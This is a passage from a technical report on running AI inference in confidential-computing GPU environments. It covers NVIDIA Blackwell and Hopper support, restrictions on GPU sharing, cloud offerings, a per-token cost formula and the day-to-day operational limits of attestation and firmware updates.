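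A product with a Blackwell GPU may not support confidential computing. A reply in the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* says that the DGX Spark doesn't support it and that the limit is specific to the GB10 chip. NVIDIA's list of supported platforms contains only AMD and Intel processors, so it also leaves out the larger chips that combine Grace processors with Blackwell GPUs. The reply suggests that those chips do support confidential computing, but the list is a more reliable guide for buyers than a one-line reply.

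Google's TPUs and AWS's Trainium chips are offered in systems designed by the company that both makes the accelerator and runs the servers. AMD's Instinct GPUs and Intel's accelerators need the same scrutiny as NVIDIA's. SEV-SNP and TDX are features of AMD's and Intel's CPUs, respectively, and putting an accelerator from the same company in the server doesn't give it a confidential mode. A buyer should ask for a document that names the accelerator, its firmware and the number of devices per VM.

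### A whole GPU, a whole server or a slice

Small customers would benefit most from sharing a GPU. The clinic's 16 GB model, for example, uses less than a tenth of a B200's usable memory. On an ordinary server, an operator could divide the GPU with MIG (Multi-Instance GPU), which splits the hardware into separate sections, or with vGPU, NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU among VMs. Both of NVIDIA's configuration templates rule out MIG and vGPU in confidential mode, so operators using these configurations cannot divide a GPU among several confidential VMs in the way NVIDIA and Microsoft presented in 2023.

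Many users can still share one GPU through one inference server. The clinic's letter would then be processed in the same batch as other customers' prompts, and the server's software would have to keep them separate. The hardware protects all the prompts from the host, but a bug in the server could show one customer another's text.

NVIDIA's documents conflict on whether several confidential VMs can share a server, each with one GPU. *Supported Platforms* states that all the GPUs on a host must go to a single VM, even in single-GPU mode. The August 2025 release notes introduce support for several confidential VMs on one Hopper server, each with one GPU, and the notes for the container software require a single VM only when that VM uses several GPUs. The release notes are more convincing, partly because the template for confidential VMs describes a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards in single-GPU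 mode, which no VM could use as described under the stricter rule.

All the sources agree that an operator must put every GPU on a host into confidential mode. According to NVIDIA, the Kubernetes component that manages this mode turns it on by default for any GPU not already using it. An operator can't split a server between confidential work and ordinary jobs that need features the mode blocks.

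On Hopper, a multi-GPU VM has to take the whole server, and the release notes list only one type of air-cooled server as supported. On Blackwell, the container software also requires a multi-GPU VM to take every GPU. An operator who wants to run two four-GPU copies of a model, which is cheaper, would have to run both in the same VM.

### What customers can rent or buy

Several cloud providers offer confidential GPU machines. Chrapek and colleagues rented their H100s from Microsoft's Azure, and CENSUS used Google Cloud. In June 2026, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of Google's Confidential G4 machines with the RTX PRO 6000, available in every region that has the ordinary G4.

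Their announcement names the processor's protection as AMD SEV, not SEV-SNP. "SEV" can be a loose name for the whole family, but if Google means it literally, the VM lacks SEV-SNP's protection against a host that tampers with its memory. NVIDIA lists SEV-SNP as the AMD technology for confidential containers with this GPU. A customer should check which version is running before sending secrets.

A confidential VM protects data from the cloud company, but not from the software running inside the VM. If the clinic buys summaries from a start-up that rents a Confidential G4 machine, Google can't read the letter under the protection's usual assumptions, but the start-up's server processes it in plaintext. The clinic therefore needs a way to check that server's software. Google's open-source Prompt Encryption SDKs handle part of this by setting up an encrypted connection that ends in an attested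 inference server, which resolves point 1 of the clinic example.

Google's Confidential Space also removes the need to trust the workload's operator. Several organisations can contribute data to a program that all of them have approved, and none can read the others' contributions. Lugani and Narjala report that support for Hopper GPUs is now generally available and that Intel's Trust Authority can serve as an independent verifier. A hospital could use Intel's service to avoid relying on Google to verify its own servers.

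| Offer | Who is kept from the data | Who or what still handles it in plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential GPU VM at a cloud company | The cloud company | The customer or service provider that controls the VM |
| Google's Confidential Space | Google, the workload's operator and the other participants | The approved program |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Google, and Apple's staff if the published software works as intended | Apple's logged software |
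| Confidential containers in a company's own data centre | The company's administrators, who can't read the weights | The model provider's software |
| Confidential bare metal | The owner of the building and servers | The AI developer that controls the machine |

Apple's service is the largest deployment in the table. It began on Apple's own chips, and Lugani and Narjala describe an extension to Google's servers with Intel TDX, Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple and Google together built an open-source host system for it. Outsiders can therefore inspect more than they can with most clouds, although NVIDIA's firmware remains closed.

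Confidential containers bring the same protection to Kubernetes. NVIDIA's design runs each pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes schedules together) in its own small confidential VM. Developers can keep their existing containers and deployment files. The design doesn't protect network connections between applications, so a service that runs across several pods has to encrypt the traffic between them itself. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* call version 1.0.0 the first general release, but support on Red Hat's OpenShift was still a preview.

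A model developer can also use confidential VMs or containers to sell a proprietary model to a company that insists on keeping its data on its own premises. NVIDIA cites Dell and SpaceXAI, which offer models for Dell's servers, and the speech company Deepgram, which works with Fortanix for key management. According to NVIDIA, the developer controls the keys to the weights, and the customer controls approved inputs, outputs and monitoring data.

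The confidential VM alone doesn't protect the company's prompts from the developer. The developer supplies the VM's image, which could copy prompts, and the VM would hide the copying from the company's administrators. The network rules in NVIDIA's template limit this risk by allowing connections only to named services, such as the key broker and the software registry. The company should enforce these rules on its own network equipment. The developer, in turn, has to worry about the company's staff, who have the server in their building and could attach the kind of interposer that broke TDX and SEV-SNP.

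Confidential bare metal suits a developer that rents whole machines and wants to run its software without a cloud hypervisor. According to NVIDIA, the owner of the servers stays outside the trust boundary. A clinic that uses the developer's service gets no extra protection from the developer.

### What it costs

Lugani and Narjala say that customers can rent Confidential G4 machines on demand, reserve them, or use cheaper spot machines that Google may reclaim, but they give no prices and don't say whether confidential machines carry a surcharge. A customer can still estimate the extra cost per token from two numbers:

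cost ratio = (1 + s) / (1 − L)

Here s is any surcharge on the rent, and L is the share of throughput lost to confidential mode. With no surcharge, a 3 per cent loss raises the cost per token by 3.1 per cent, and NVIDIA's worst result on the B300, a 7.5 per cent loss, raises it by 8.1 per cent. The unpatched SGLang server lost 38.9 per cent, which would raise the cost per token by 64 per cent, so the choice of software could easily affect the cost per token more than a surcharge does.

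The ban on slicing can cost more than either. If the clinic's provider needs only a quarter of a GPU, it pays up to four times as much for a whole one as for a slice priced in proportion, unless it finds other work for the rest. The same applies when a model needs two Hopper GPUs but the provider has to take eight. Spot machines rent for less, but each replacement has to pass attestation and load the weights again.

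### Running the service from day to day

NVIDIA says in its FAQ that many supported workloads need no code changes to run in confidential mode, though it advertises the mode as needing none. The August 2025 release notes list dozens of functions that fail. For example, a program can't register its own memory for fast transfers to the GPU, a common technique called pinning. Asad and Grunseid found the same limit in 2026 and changed their server to skip the registration request. According to the notes, confidential mode also doesn't support CUDA's Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs use a GPU at once, or running a program built for a newer CUDA version on an older driver. An operator should therefore test the exact container it plans to deploy.

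The driver on a B200 reserves 700 MB of GPU memory in confidential mode, about 0.4 per cent of the 183 GB that programs can use. For the clinic's model, that memory would hold the KV cache for about 5,300 tokens, or two letters with their summaries. This rarely matters in production. But inference servers often size the cache as a share of free memory, so a careful speed comparison should set the cache size explicitly in both modes.

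Confidential mode blocks GPU profiling, which makes the cause of a slow reply harder to find. Asad and Grunseid advise operators to measure how the VM's processor spends its time, put time markers in the server's code and watch total throughput instead. The template for confidential VMs also disables remote login and administrator shells inside them. This stops a rogue administrator from reading prompts, but engineers can't log in to investigate a fault either. The practical alternative is to reproduce the fault on a machine without secrets.

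A new VM image, GPU driver or firmware version changes the measurements, so the operator has to add the new reference values to the key service's policy before restarting anything. The policy also has to accept the old values until every server is updated, because a server that restarts before its update can't get the key without them. The operator should remove the old values afterwards.

NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that a Hopper server with firmware 1.8.0 or later can't return to 1.7.1 or earlier. The August 2025 release requires 1.8.0, so an operator who updates the firmware for that release can't go back. Lenovo Press publishes the versions that Lenovo has tested on its own servers. Using those versions reduces the risk of a bad combination, but trying the update on one spare machine first is safer.

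NVIDIA's operations guide warns that if someone clears the GPU's ready state after attestation, the driver won't load again until the whole VM restarts. The service then has to repeat attestation and reload the model.

Host maintenance can also interrupt the service. Google now offers live migration for confidential VMs on its C3D machines, which have no GPUs. Migrating a VM with a GPU is harder because its data includes gigabytes of protected GPU memory that the host can't read, and its encrypted session is tied to one physical GPU. Until a cloud company documents live migration for confidential GPU VMs, an operator should plan to stop each one during maintenance and run a second one to take over.

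A deployment depends on the chip makers for as long as it operates. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so a failure of its verification service wouldn't stop a model that is already running, but it could stop a replacement from starting. Services that give clients fresh proof every few minutes, as the OpenPcc prototype does, would be affected sooner. NVIDIA's templates allow a local cache of its verification data, which helps during an outage. The cached data has to expire, though, or the deployment would keep accepting a GPU after NVIDIA had revoked its certificate.
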